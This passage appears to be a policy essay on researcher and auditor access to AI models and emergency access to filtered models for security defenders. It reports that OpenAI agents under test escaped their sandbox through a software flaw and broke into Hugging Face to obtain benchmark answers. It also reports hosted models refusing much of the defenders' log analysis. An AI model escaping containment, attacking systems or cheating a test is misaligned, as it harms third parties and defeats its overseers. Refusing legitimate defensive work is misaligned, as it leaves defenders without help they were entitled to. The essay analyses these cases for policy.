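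| Background information | See the training data, earlier versions, related models and details of the design | Did the model memorise the answers? |

Researchers told Bucknall and Trager that missing information about a model limited the conclusions they could draw. For example, a researcher might establish that a model can do a task, but without details of its training, she could only guess why.

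Limiting access to what each project needs reduces the number of people who could leak a model's internals. But somebody has to judge those needs, and if the developer does, it could reject a study that might embarrass it. The limit also hinders exploratory work, because researchers who do not yet know what they will find cannot easily prove that they need access.

Access matters more in audits, since a regulator or a customer may rely on the result. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need to see more than inputs and outputs. An auditor with access to the internals can calculate gradients, which show how a small change to an input would affect the output, and use them to find the changes most likely to break a safeguard, while an auditor with only an API has to keep guessing. They also wanted auditors to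 fine-tune models and to see documentation, data and the developer's own test results. To limit the risk of leaks, they suggested specialised APIs, secure rooms on the developer's premises and legal agreements.

An audit through an API can still prove that a model is dangerous, because a harmful answer counts however the auditor obtained it. A clean result is less conclusive. Even if every safeguard holds against an auditor's 10,000 prompts, an attacker with a better search method may quickly succeed. The researchers whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed thought that future evaluations would need more than the simple access that sufficed for most tests in 2023, but they disagreed about how soon interpretability would produce dependable tests. Until it does, the main reason to give auditors access to a model's internals is that it allows stronger attacks and fine-tuning, which already work.

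### A public host for models

In 2022 an American task force was designing a National AI Research Resource to give academics data and computing power. Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane proposed in *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* that it should offer models too. The resource would host some models itself and connect researchers to others hosted by their developers. Researchers could spend their public computing budgets on either. They could easily get access to most models but would have to apply for those with a high potential for misuse. The host would watch for suspicious activity, such as the mass production of political text.

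The proposal was cheap by the standards of the field. Anderljung and colleagues estimated that one study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 had probably used about $24 of API access. For about $9.5 million, the price of training one large model, the government could have given some 19,000 American doctoral students in AI $500 each to study existing models.

This would have been a public version of Shevlane's shared host. The proposal identified persuading companies to take part as the likely main difficulty, and suggested paying them, promising strong security and starting with models built by academics. The difficulty has lasted, and companies with closed models still mostly give academics credits and accounts rather than letting them inspect the models' internals.

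Official evaluators get more access. The British and American institutes, for instance, have tested leading American models with the safeguards switched off. Private evaluators need an invitation. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI (2026) engaged METR and Redwood Research, two research non-profits, to assess the models' behaviour, and said the two organisations would publish the terms of their engagement along with their findings. Publishing the terms is good practice because it lets readers judge how independent the work was. However, the assessment came only after the attack. OpenAI had also deactivated and encrypted an internal prototype involved in the attack and restricted research access to it. This is a sensible precaution, but it means OpenAI decides whether anyone can study that model further.

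### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether AI agents can turn software flaws into working attacks. To find the upper limit of their abilities, it ran them without the filters that normally block high-risk hacking. The models could reach the outside world only through a program for installing software packages. They exploited an unknown flaw in that program to reach the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into it to get them.

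The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events, most of them failed attempts, and wanted to use AI to work out what the agents had done and which damage was real. This meant submitting large numbers of genuine attack commands and pieces of malicious code, which the hosted models' safeguards blocked (Hugging Face, 2026, *Security incident disclosure*). The company later said these models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work".

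Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the days Hugging Face would have expected, and the stolen passwords and access keys in the log never left Hugging Face's systems.

A filter that checks only the text of a request cannot distinguish an investigator from an attacker when both submit the same command. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission". The software developer Simon Willison called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models harms software security. The incident also illustrates the immunity that Shevlane's reply left out, because that week Hugging Face needed a tool that nobody could switch off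 and had no interest in setting common rules.

David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, used the case to argue that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. But a filter that let through every request containing attack code would also help attackers, and Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The case also doesn't show that every closed model would have refused. The newsletter tl;dr sec pointed out that Hugging Face's detailed report named Anthropic's models but did not mention trying OpenAI's.

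The incident is also a poor example of attackers profiting from unrestricted open models. The attacking models were closed, and OpenAI, their developer, had removed the usual filters for a test. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concludes that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. Howard had warned that the people with full access to a model would have the greatest advantage over everyone else. In July, OpenAI had that access, and the attack came from its own experiment, which was not subject to its rules for customers.

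Hugging Face has the hardware and expertise to run models. A regional hospital that downloaded the same weights might have neither. Delangue's business also depends on open models. He may still be right about the refusals, but his interest is a reason for caution about the general lesson.

### Access in an emergency

Anthropic already had a procedure for exceptions. When it blocked a request from the security specialist Graham Helton in April 2026, the error message directed him to an application form (Helton, 2026, *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*). Hugging Face could in principle have applied before it was attacked, but in mid-July the programme covered Opus and Sonnet, not Fable, and under Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, applicants had to let the company retain their data. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme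 only after the attack.

The October version is a better fit because the Defense Access tier in Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards* covers this kind of investigation. But Anthropic still warns other users that its filters may interrupt malware analysis, so a company that has never applied would face the same obstacle today. The target for deciding an application is two days, half the length of the July attack.

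The provider would therefore have to verify organisations before an attack. A hospital or hosting company could register and name the people allowed to declare an emergency. During an attack, the provider would relax its filters for a few days so that those people could analyse logs and malicious code, while still blocking requests to write attacks on anyone else's systems. Afterwards, the provider's staff would review the records.

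The provider could not rely on an ordinary login to verify who was asking. Hugging Face's attackers had stolen credentials, and intruders with stolen credentials could declare the emergency themselves. Calling back a number registered in advance would be safer, for the same reason it works against cloned voices. A national cybersecurity agency could keep the register and require every major provider to honour it, so companies would no longer decide who counts as a defender. This would be a small example of the public control Shevlane had in mind.

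Emergency access would still leave two problems. Investigators may not want to send live passwords to another company, even one that has approved them. And a provider cannot give registered investigators access while its model is offline, as Fable 5 was for nearly three weeks in June. Hugging Face's advice covers both problems: before an emergency, defenders should choose and test a capable model that they can run on their own computers, which for now means an open-weight one.
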